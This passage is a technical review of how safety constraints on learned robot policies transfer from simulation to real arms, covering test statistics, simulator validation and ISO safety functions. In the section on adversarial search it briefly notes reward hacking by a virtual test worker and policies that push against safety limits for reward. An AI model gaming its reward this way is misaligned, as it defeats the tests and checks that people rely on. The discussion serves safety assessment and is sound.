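As and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way will meet the real budget if, at every state and action, the penalty is at least as large as the worst-case discrepancy term. Nobody can calculate that term from simulation alone, because it depends on the real robot's dynamics. As and colleagues acknowledge this and use λv as a substitute. In an appendix, they give conditions under which v limits the largest discrepancy, with high probability:

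> D_max ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The C terms don't depend on v and grow at most slowly with n. Using more simulators therefore shrinks the last two terms, but it doesn't reduce ε, the mismatch between the real robot and the randomised simulators taken together. The proof assumes that ε is small.

This assumption excludes some of the most worrying errors. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which As and colleagues use to measure the mismatch, is infinite if the real robot can do something that no simulator produces. If every simulated gripper holds its part perfectly, no variation in mass or friction will make the arm drop one. The simulators' predictions may then be nearly identical, so v will be close to zero even though the real arm may still drop a metal bracket on the worker's hand.

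The terms that depend on n are also too large to be useful. The proof assumes the robot has a finite number of states, and the bound grows with that number. For 1,000 states and eight simulators, one of these terms alone is more than 30 times the greatest possible distance between two states. A real arm with continuous joint angles has far more states. Support for using eight simulators therefore comes from the experiments.

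The theorem also covers only errors in the dynamics. It assumes that the policy receives the true state, and that the cost function and starting conditions are the same in simulation and reality. It therefore does not cover errors in a camera's estimate of where the worker's hand is, or a force-based cost that uses the wrong skin stiffness.

As and colleagues have a reasonable practical case for their substitute. They tested it on six simulated tasks, with a second simulator in place of the real system so that they could measure the gap in cost. The average penalty was larger than the gap in every task, though only slightly for a walking humanoid. They also found that v peaked near the upright position for a pole balancing on a cart, where a small push determines which way the pole falls, and rose sharply when a simulated four-legged robot stumbled or flipped over.

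In one of the six tasks, which used a race car, all the training simulators had the same error. They left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included. SPiDR was the only method that met the constraint, probably because its penalty made the car drive more slowly, and these forces matter less at low speed.

The method can therefore protect against an error that all the simulators share, provided that the missing effect matters most in situations the penalty already discourages. That condition may not hold at the handover bench. A slow movement through free space is easy to predict, so v is low there. If every simulated worker waits for the part, the penalty does not train the policy to handle a real worker who suddenly leans across the arm.

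The developer also needs the real robot to choose λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. The developer then tests the policy on the real robot and lowers λ step by step until the real cost is close to the budget. If the first value is high enough, the first deployment is safe, and the later ones only improve performance. But the developer has to judge from experience whether the first value is high enough, and has the least experience with a new robot before its first run.

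Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee belongs to the training procedure and not to a particular policy in its real surroundings. Their own method, Dejavu, tests each new policy on real data before the robot uses it. The data come from an older policy that is already running safely. For each recorded run, Dejavu multiplies together, step by step, the ratio

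> probability that the new policy takes the recorded action / probability that the old policy takes it

It then weights the recorded costs by this product, so a cost counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely to cause it. It uses the weighted costs to calculate an upper confidence limit on the new policy's real expected cost, and approves the policy if that limit is low enough. A poor simulator increases the amount of data the test requires but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

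The test needs a safe policy to start from, and the new policy has to behave similarly to it. The proof assumes a known upper limit on the weights, which can grow very fast. If the new policy is 2% more likely to take each recorded action, the weight after a 500-step handover is 1.02⁵⁰⁰, or about 20,000. Dejavu is therefore better suited to small updates of a working controller than to a first installation.

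### Violations in simulation and on hardware

The most direct evidence about transfer comes from running the same policies in simulation and on the real robot and counting violations. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models were trained on demonstrations of safe behaviour, without a cost budget. In the Clutter task, a Franka arm had to pick an object out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In a shortened Cabinet task, it had to open a drawer without knocking anything over.

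Peng and colleagues tested each model in the original scene and in scenes where the target object looked different or the objects had moved. The table shows how many of the 30 runs in simulation and the 30 on the real arm had a violation.

| Task and scene | π0.5: simulated / real | π0: simulated / real | GR00T N1.6: simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
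| Clutter, changed | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, original | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

Over the whole experiment, the simulated arm had 46 violations in 360 runs, and the real arm had 123 in the same number of runs. In the changed Clutter scenes, the simulated arm had none in 90 runs, and the real arm had 53. A fixed correction factor would not help, because the real arm had fewer violations than the simulated one in three of the twelve comparisons.

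The simulator predicted success much better than it predicted violations. Across the twelve comparisons, the correlation between simulated and real rates was 0.91 for success and 0.09 for violations. Peng and colleagues conclude that the same kinds of unsafe behaviour appear in both settings, but at different rates.

Some of the difference may come from the method, because the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real violations while an automatic monitor judged the simulated ones. But the difference in scoring is unlikely to explain a change from 0 to 53. A developer who relied on the absence of violations in simulation in Clutter would have badly misjudged the robot's safety once the objects moved.

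He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a navigation policy for the Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with a limit on the average cost of its worst episodes (*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*). In simulation, the policy succeeded in 98.3% of its runs and had a "safety rate" of 99.1%. They report that it transferred successfully to the real robot.

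To compute the safety rate, a program takes each test state, calculates every action the policy might choose if the sensor readings were slightly wrong, and checks that all of them keep a set margin. The rate is the share of states that pass. In simulation, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint had a safety rate of 98.4% but collided in 15% of its runs, so a high safety rate does not rule out frequent collisions.

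*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned policy on a UR3e arm that picked small objects, such as screws, out of a person's open palm. In simulation, the policy exceeded a force limit of 50 N in 0.2% of episodes. In 360 real handovers with twelve volunteers, the measured force always stayed below 10 N.

This is an encouraging result for a task close to that of the handover arm, but the real robot used a different controller from the one that produced the simulated figure. Mulkana and colleagues had added a filter to smooth the policy's commands and a shield that reduced the speed whenever the calculated kinetic energy would have exceeded 0.30 joules. They did so because the policy alone could not guarantee safety once they added random variation to its simulated actions. The low forces are therefore evidence for the policy and the shield together.

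The simulated hand was a flat plate weighing 0.5 kg. The real hands belonged to volunteers, who were also easier to work with than many factory workers. They had been told to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot, which a worker looking the other way would not do. This help was probably useful, since in a separate test only half of 30 reaches ended within a centimetre of the target.

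None of the three studies reports violation rates for one unchanged controller both in simulation and with real people. Mestres and colleagues did hardware runs but reported no violation rates for them.

### Validating a simulator for a particular use

Engineers can check a simulator against real data, but each method can establish only a limited amount. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which compares how several policies perform in simulation with how they perform in reality. A value near 1 means that the simulator is good at identifying the better policies, but its violation rates may still be wrong. For example, a simulator that always showed a tenth of the real violations would have a correlation of 1.

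In ISO's terms, a simulator can be valid for one use and not for another, as the results of Peng and colleagues illustrate. In every setting, the three models ranked in the same order by safe success in their simulator as on the real arm. A developer could reasonably use the simulator to choose which model to develop further, but not to estimate how often that model would knock something over.

Another check is the offline replay error. Engineers record a real run, feed the recorded commands to the simulator and measure how far the simulated states drift from the real ones:

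> error = average over all time steps of (distance between simulated and real state)²

This takes little effort and requires no new runs on the real robot. But the average can hide errors at the moments that matter for safety. A 10-millisecond contact takes up 0.1% of a ten-second handover, so even a large error during the contact may barely affect the average. An assessor would need separate figures for free movement, braking, grasping and contact.

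The same recordings could test SPiDR's main assumption. For each recorded step, engineers would compare the real next state with the range of states that the randomised simulators predict. If the real arm often ends up outside that range, the simulators share an error. This test can only find errors in recorded situations, which are unlikely to include a worker falling against the moving arm.

### What a transfer claim should record

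A developer who claims that a constraint will hold on the real robot should document the basis for this in enough detail for an assessor to find the claim's limits. For their simulated benchmarks, As and colleagues provide much of this detail in tables of the parameters they varied in training and testing. For the real race car, they give the throttle range and refer readers to their published code for the other ranges.

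For the handover arm, part of the record might look like this. The values are invented.

| Quantity varied | Range in training | Real data behind the range | Conditions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of the part | 0.1–2 kg | Weights of all current parts | Parts gripped off-centre |
| Joint friction | ±30% around the measured value | Tests on one new arm | Worn gears, cold starts |
| Delay in hand tracking | 20–80 ms | One week of camera logs | Frozen images, gloves that confuse the camera |
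| Speed of the worker's hand | 0–1.6 m/s | Recordings of 12 people | New employees, two people at the bench |

The third column shows whether a range reflects measurements or guesses. A range of ±30% around a value from one new arm gives little information about an arm after three years of use. The parameters may also vary together. For example, cold grease can increase friction in every joint at once, and training that draws each value independently will rarely produce that combination.

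The record should also give the exact version of the policy and of any filter or shield that was active, since a change to either can alter the robot's behaviour. It should define the cost and the budget for both the simulation and the real robot, and state who or what counted the violations in each. If the developer used real trials to adjust a parameter such as λ, the final violation rate should come from new trials, because the earlier ones helped select the policy.

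Some of the conditions left out are certain to occur at the bench, such as new employees and worn gears. For each one, the developer can extend the simulator and check it against new measurements, test the condition on the real arm with an instrument in place of the worker, or exclude it from the permitted use. An exclusion works only if something at the bench enforces it, such as a sensor that stops the arm when a second person approaches.

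## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

If the developer runs the finished handover policy on the real arm and finds no violations, the true violation rate could still be well above zero, because a policy that fails once in a hundred episodes will usually complete ten without a violation. Violation-free trials put an upper limit on the rate, but the limit falls slowly as trials accumulate.

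### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the probability that a trial ends in a violation. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% confidence bound, the tester finds the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten successes in ten trials rule out only failure probabilities above about 26%, and five successes in five trials rule out only those above about 45%. SPiDR's hardware tests used five or ten trials per policy, so even a perfect record could not have ruled out failure probabilities below these limits.

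For large n, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a claimed failure rate below 1%.

If some trials fail, the tester can use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the failure rate p at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. One failure raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. A tester who wants to show a rate below 1% and allow for one failure therefore needs about 470 trials.

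Testers have to set their test plan before they start. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that bounds for a fixed number of trials don't hold under optional stopping, where testers decide when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 1% of trials and the tester starts again after every failure until 300 trials in a row are clean. Each attempt has only a 5% chance of reaching 300, but the tester will eventually get there, after about 1,900 trials on average. Reporting only the last 300 would be badly misleading.

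Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. The phrase is also easy to misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which nobody can calculate without some prior belief about the system's failure rate.

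### From episodes to hours

Each of the handover arm's episodes lasts ten seconds, so the arm completes 360 an hour in continuous use. A 1% chance of violation per episode gives an average of 3.6 violating episodes an hour. At a bench where a worker takes a thousand parts a day, the same chance gives an average of ten violating episodes a day.

For a rate λ per hour, the chance of no event in T hours is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning as before gives T = 3/λ. Showing fewer than one dangerous event per million hours therefore takes about three million failure-free hours, or some 340 years of one robot's operation. (PFHd, the hourly figure in machine-safety standards, concerns dangerous failures of a safety function and is not a collision rate.)

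| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free episodes needed | Continuous running time |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% of episodes | 29 | 5 minutes |
| Below 1% of episodes | 299 | 50 minutes |
| Below 1 in 100,000 episodes | About 300,000 | 35 days |
| Below 1 per million hours | About 1.1 billion | 340 years |

The testing required for the first two rows is easy to do, even on hardware. The third row is feasible for a company with several robot arms and a way to test them without endangering anyone. No test programme could complete the testing for the last row before release.

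Anyone who reports an hourly rate has to say which hours it counts. A thousand ten-second handovers keep the arm moving for less than three hours of an eight-hour shift, so the same number of violations gives a rate almost three times as high per hour of motion as per hour of the shift.

### Trials that are not independent

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. *Physical AI* points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Three hundred handovers in one afternoon share the same lighting and camera calibration. If the calibration drifts after a week, none of those trials would have revealed the problem.

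In the 360 real ContactRL handovers, the force never reached 10 N. If the handovers were all independent, the chance of exceeding 10 N would be below 0.8% per handover. But they involved only twelve volunteers. If some people reliably reach in a way that pushes the force above 10 N and others never do, the effective sample size is twelve, and the data rule out only that more than 22% of people are in the first group.

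Software can produce correlated failures by itself. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, collect several reasons. A first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make the next failure more likely. Inputs also tend to change gradually, so a system that enters a region of inputs where it fails may stay there for a while. For example, the arm might fail when a worker stands unusually close to the bench, and the worker will probably still be there for the next handover.

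Salako and Zhao find that doubts about independence can substantially weaken a reliability claim, though not in every case. In some of their scenarios, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few, because a few isolated failures can indicate that failures don't come in runs, while a record with none leaves that open.

### Tests that differ from real use

The trials must also include the same conditions as real use, in the same proportions. Suppose the arm violates its limit in 1% of handovers to a hurried worker and never otherwise. If workers hurry in one test in a hundred, the tester will measure a rate of about 1 in 10,000. If they hurry in one real handover in ten, the actual rate is ten times higher. Running more tests with the same proportion of hurried workers would make the tester more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

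*Physical AI* notes that the usual confidence bounds do not establish robustness to such shifts. Statistical methods alone cannot fix this, so a developer also needs evidence of the conditions in actual use, such as recordings of how people work at the bench. The developer can then test each condition in proportion to how often it occurs, or report a separate bound for each. Separate bounds are more informative but require more testing, since each condition needs its own few hundred trials to bound the failure rate at even 1%.

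### Starting from prior confidence

An assessor usually has some information about a system before testing it. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to include this information when assessing autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate already meets an engineering goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

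To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's fatality rate per mile is no higher than a human driver's, the classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles are enough. With only 10% prior confidence, 476 million are needed.

When no failures occur and the rates are small, their result is close to

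> n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) / θ) / (p − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence and p the rate to be shown. If the handover developer wants to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 and is already 90% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the formula asks for about 830 clean trials, compared with 3,000 from the rule of three. At 10% prior confidence it asks for about 5,700.

The saving is real only if the 90% prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, which is more plausible than strong prior confidence in a neural network. No number of failure-free trials can support a claim of a failure rate below the goal ε, because the stated belief contains no information about lower rates.

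### After retraining

All these bounds apply to one fixed policy. Retraining changes the network's weights, and each weight can influence many actions, so an update meant to speed up the handover of brackets may also change how the arm moves near a worker's face. The earlier trials then apply to a policy that no longer controls the arm. *Physical AI* observes that a different control rate or observation history also alters the system under evaluation, so running the same network at 100 Hz instead of 50 Hz requires a new argument.

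If the developer discards the old evidence after every update, the update schedule limits how low a failure rate anyone can claim. An arm that makes 250,000 handovers a year makes about 21,000 in a month. A policy that changes every month therefore never accumulates evidence from more than about 21,000 handovers, which supports an upper bound of about 1 in 7,000 on its failure rate.

Keeping all the old evidence requires certainty that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate the effect of being slightly less than certain. In their example, version B of a vehicle replaces version A, which has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim above.

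| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further fatality-free miles needed for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, B needs far more driving than A did. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had strong prior confidence that A was safe, but the assessor's only belief about B is how it compares with A. A's record cannot reduce the 20% chance that this comparison is wrong. Past a certain point, more clean miles for A increase the requirement for B, because they make it look more likely that A is safer than B.

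Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, object to the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it when a system's surroundings change. In their example, an unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones. They leave software updates to future work, so for the handover arm this result is most relevant to moving the same policy to a similar bench.

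A developer can also test the old and new policies against each other. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a sequential test in which the number of trials depends on how hard the two policies are to tell apart. Because the stopping rule is part of the method, the tester can look at the results along the way. *Physical AI* reports that a test of this kind saves up to 32% of the trials in comparisons of 10 to 50 trials. Such comparisons work well for success rates, but they would almost certainly miss a rise in violations from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, since even at the higher rate 50 trials have only a 0.5% chance of containing a violation.

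### Correcting simulated results with a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, and a method called prediction-powered inference lets them replace some real trials without requiring the simulator to be right. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms:

1. Draw a large number of test situations at random from the intended use, and recreate each one in the simulator.
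2. Run the policy in all of them in simulation.
3. Choose a few of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot as well.
4. Average the simulated scores, then add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the paired runs.

> estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score)

If the simulator scores the policy ten points too high on average, the second term tends to subtract ten points. The estimate is therefore correct on average even with a poor simulator. A good simulator makes the differences more consistent, so measuring them takes fewer real runs.

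Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that picked up and placed about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired trials and 700 more in simulation, the width of the 90% confidence interval for the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that precision took over 25% fewer real trials than it would have with hardware alone. For the other policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was about 20%. There was no reduction in a set of conditions where the correlation was close to zero.

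Control variates use the same idea but multiply the simulated scores by a factor that reflects how well they predict the real ones. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show that, with n paired trials and k extra simulated ones, the best factor gives

> variance of the estimate = (variance of real scores / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where ρ is the correlation. They estimated how close a self-driving car comes to other vehicles at intersections, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. The correlation was above 0.9, and 138 paired trials did the work of 807 real ones. For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07 and the method saved practically nothing. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance of the final estimate still fell by only about 6%, partly because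 the model used up some of the paired trials.

Earlier versions of a policy can supply the extra data too. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on tests of five earlier driving policies, then used it to help evaluate a sixth. This cut the variance of the estimate by 38.4% compared with using only the 200 tests of the sixth policy. All the tests were simulated, with a detailed simulation standing in for the road. Old results improve the predictor but never count as results for the new policy, so the method still needs fresh trials of the new policy in the conditions where it will be used. It is a sound way to get some use from test results that retraining would otherwise make worthless.

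How the confidence interval is calculated also matters. Badithela and colleagues use a method that is valid for any number of trials. They found that intervals from control variates could miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows, and that adding simulated trials could make this worse.

For safety, the main limitation is that these methods estimate averages, while dangerous events are rare. The problem is visible from a simple inequality:

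> P(real violation) ≤ P(simulated violation) + P(real violation where the simulation shows none)

Millions of simulated episodes can make the first term on the right very precise, but only paired real trials give information about the second. If 60 pairs contain no violation that the simulator missed, the upper bound on the probability of such a miss is still about 5% by the rule of three. The bound on the real failure rate therefore still depends on the number of real trials, unless there is independent reason to think the simulator cannot miss a violation. Peng and colleagues' results for the rearranged tableware, where only the real arm had violations, give little reason to think so.

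### Making rare failures common

Even in a simulator, rare failures take a long time to appear. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy for the four-legged Go2 that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. A tester needs about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

Importance sampling shortens this by testing dangerous situations more often than they occur, then correcting for the exaggeration. Each failure counts with a weight:

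> weight = probability of the situation in real use / probability of the situation in the test
>
> estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of tests

Suppose a worker's hand moves unusually fast in 1 of every 1,000 handovers, and the policy violates its limit in 1% of those and in no others. The true violation rate is 1 in 100,000. The tester makes the hand move fast in half of 10,000 simulated handovers and sees about 50 violations. Each violation has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would have needed five million handovers to produce 50 violations.

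Traffic researchers have used this approach for years. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that the approach gives statistically meaningful estimates of risk with far fewer simulated miles than ordinary sampling.

The estimate is accurate only if the probabilities in the weights are accurate. If hands actually move fast in 1 of every 100 handovers, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and the simulation will not reveal the mistake. The test must also be able to produce every kind of failure. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that the method can fail when the test distribution does not cover the situations that matter. For example, a tester who concentrates on fast hands may never discover that the arm also drops greasy parts. The Go2 evaluation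 guards against this by mixing in some ordinary sampling, which keeps every situation possible, but a situation that is rare in both parts of the mixture can still be missed.

### Bounding a policy's violations in simulation

Probably-approximately-safe verification runs a policy many times and derives both a bound on its violation rate and a map of the states in which the bound should hold. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, draw this map by fitting a barrier function to recorded runs. A function with many adjustable parameters can fit a particular set of runs by luck, so the bound becomes looser with every parameter. With N runs, k violations and d parameters, the theorem they rely on keeps the violation probability below ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if

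> C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ, summing i from 0 to k + d − 1

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one parameter and no violations, the condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which is the failure-free bound again.

Prashant and Easwaran used 1,000 runs and δ = 0.001 on two standard simulated tasks. After ordinary training, they bounded the violation probability between 11% and 41% for Ant, a four-legged walker, and between 21% and 48% for CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. They then trained further from states between the two corresponding safe regions, and the bounds tightened to 9% and 18% for Ant and 10% and 15% for CartPole.

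This is a useful way to direct training towards situations in which safety is uncertain, but the rates are very high. At 18%, the handover arm would have 65 violating episodes an hour. The figures may also be slightly too low, because the simplified formula behind them gives a bound of zero when there is one parameter and no violations, and no finite number of runs can justify a bound of zero. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the sampled runs are representative of deployment. They ran no real trials, so the result applies to hardware only as far as the simulator is accurate.

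### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for failures directly instead of trying to sample realistic situations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) connected the control software of a factory transport robot to a simulator and trained a virtual worker to collide with the robot. At each step the worker chose a walking speed and a turning rate, and received a large reward for a collision and a small one for getting close to the moving robot. Collisions with a stationary robot did not count.

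When its reward depended on the riskiest moment of each run, the trained worker found more collisions than a randomly moving one in 24 of 27 comparisons. In one collision, the worker went through a gap between the areas covered by the robot's laser scanners. An engineer could fix that gap at once, without knowing how often a real worker would walk through it.

But the virtual worker tended to repeat the same successful collision, and it found only a slightly wider variety of collisions than random movement did. Huck and colleagues also warn about reward hacking, where the worker collects reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) addresses the repetition by searching explicitly for varied failures, and human-robot collaboration is one of its applications.

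Newer searches can use generated video instead of a physics engine. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) edits images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, then predicts what a policy would do there. In one scene, a policy told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand with the gripper. The paper recommends combining large-scale video tests with careful small-scale tests on hardware, which is sensible because a video model may show a contact that would not happen or miss one that would.

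A search for failures does not measure the failure rate, whether or not it finds any. If the virtual worker causes 500 collisions in 20,000 runs, the collision rate is not 2.5%, because the search was steering the worker toward collisions. If it causes none, the rule of three still does not apply, because the runs were not a random sample of real work and each depended on the results of earlier ones. Most of the runs may have tested only a small part of the problem.

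A search that finds no failures is still some evidence of safety, and the evidence is stronger if the search is good at finding failures. Engineers can measure this by planting known faults, such as a blind spot in the hand tracking, and counting how many the search discovers. However, this doesn't show how well the search finds faults that nobody thought of. When a search does find a failure, importance sampling can use it to help estimate the failure rate, but only with a credible figure for how often the situation occurs.

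### Counting failures in operation

Operation after release produces far more data than any test programme. A thousand identical arms running continuously would accumulate three million hours in about four months. The data also come from real workers in real conditions, which removes the largest source of doubt about simulated results. But people are exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulates, so expected field data cannot justify the first release.

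An assessor with poor records can lose this advantage. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study software that either allows a vehicle's planned movement or intervenes. The software can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. They show that if the records do not distinguish these two kinds of failure, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. They describe a log that records the software version and operating conditions for every decision, so the assessor can analyse each combination separately.

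Interventions are hard to judge afterwards. If the handover arm stops and nobody gets hurt, the log does not show whether the stop prevented a blow. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop, usually with a simulator, whose accuracy is again in doubt.

Frequent minor events, such as protective stops, may not reliably predict rare injuries. At the bench, a falling number of stops might mean that the policy has improved, but it might also mean that workers have learned to keep away or that a sensor no longer detects them. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on a similar trend, how often human drivers take over from autonomous vehicles, though they consider it useful for planning.

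Field data are well suited to checking a claim the developer has already made. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes safety performance indicators as a known way to monitor whether such claims remain valid. If the claimed rate is 1 violation in 100,000 handovers, an arm should have about 2.5 violations a year. If the claim were true, the chance of six or more in a year would be 4%, so a sixth violation within a year would be a good reason to reopen the safety argument.

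A company can also expand use in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which past safe operation supports a prediction for a limited future period, and the scale of deployment depends on that prediction. After 20,000 handovers without a violation at one bench, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 1.5 in 10,000, or at most 0.15 expected violations in the next thousand handovers. The company might accept that risk at a low speed, where a violation would be unlikely to injure anyone. Evidence from the slow stage would only partly support a faster one, because raising the speed changes how the arm behaves and how people respond to it.

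## Protective functions that limit a learned policy

A company can limit a handover policy even if it cannot show that the policy is safe. Companies usually seek certification by treating the policy as untrusted. A separate part of the control system monitors the arm's speed, force, position or distance from the worker, and slows or stops the arm at a fixed limit, whatever the policy commands. This is a safety function because its failure would immediately raise the risk of injury. Engineers can design and test it by conventional methods without explaining what the neural network does.

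To enforce a speed limit on the handover arm, a safety controller might use measurements from sensors in the joints to calculate the gripper's speed and compare it with a limit of 0.25 m/s. If the gripper exceeds the limit, a circuit cuts the power to the motors and the brakes engage. The policy runs on another computer, which cannot change the limit.

### How ISO 13849 grades a safety function

ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of control systems, grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. The designer determines the required level from how badly someone could be hurt, how often people come near the hazard and whether they could avoid it. The level a function achieves depends largely on its PFHd, the average probability per hour that it fails dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when it should, so PFHd does not count faults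 that stop the arm unnecessarily.

| Performance level | PFHd (per hour) | Average time to a dangerous failure, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Checking such a figure by observation would take a thousand years, so engineers calculate it from the reliability of the components, the share of dangerous faults that built-in tests detect (the diagnostic coverage) and the way the components are arranged. ISO 13849 divides these arrangements into five categories. Categories B and 1 have a single channel without tests, and category 1 uses better-proven components. Category 2 adds regular tests. In category 3, which usually has two channels, no single fault can disable the function. Category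 4 also has to withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

A failure in any part of the chain can disable the speed limit, so its PFHd is roughly the sum of the parts' values. If the joint sensors have a PFHd of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the safety controller and brakes have 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ each, the speed limit as a whole has about 4 × 10⁻⁷. In *New standards for industrial robots*, Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) consider a protective stop that runs through a robot at PL b and a gripper at PL c. If the designer doesn't know the individual PFHd values, they can claim at most PL b for the combined function.

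A safety function's performance level (PL) depends on more than its PFHd. MiR's *Safety functions overview* for one of its mobile robots grades a function PL c, although its PFHd of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ is well within the range for PL d. ISO 13849 also has requirements for software and for systematic failures, which come from design mistakes rather than worn or broken parts. In ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, a member of the committee that revised ISO 10218 argues that systematic failures are the greater concern in complex technology.

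### What PFHd leaves out

A PFHd of 4 × 10⁻⁷ looks like a chance of injury per hour, but it covers only part of that risk:

> injuries per hour = injuries while the safety functions work + injuries because a safety function has failed

PFHd helps limit only the last term. Suppose the policy touches the worker in 1% of its ten-second episodes, always below the speed limit. That is 3.6 contacts per hour of continuous running, nine million times the PFHd, but none of them is a failure of the safety function. The PFHd would be the same if the policy never touched anyone, so it cannot be used to judge how well a policy chooses its actions.

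This protection also depends on physical conditions. According to MiR's overview, personnel detection stops the robot inside its protective field if the payload, its centre of mass and the friction are within specification. On an oily floor, the robot could slide into someone even if every safety component worked correctly.

The policy affects the last term through how often it triggers the safety function. If the speed limit has failed without being detected, a policy that tries to exceed it ten times an hour will soon move the arm too fast, while one that rarely tries may do no harm before the next test finds the fault. The usual calculation for category 2 assumes at least a hundred tests for every demand on the function. A policy that earns more reward by operating at the limit could trigger the function too often for that assumption to hold.

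### What changed in ISO 10218

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, required PL d with category 3 for safety functions by default. The 2025 edition also accepts designs with a PFHd below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, even if they have only one channel. The committee member in ELE Times explains that a category 2 design needs a mean time to dangerous failure of 62 years and 90% diagnostic coverage to meet that limit. At the limit, a single function would fail dangerously about once in 258 years of continuous running, and a fleet of a thousand arms would have about four such failures a year.

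KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists, discusses whether single-channel safety designs will now spread through robotics. The committee member hopes the change will make robots cheaper and allow new sensors, such as cameras that measure depth by timing reflected light.

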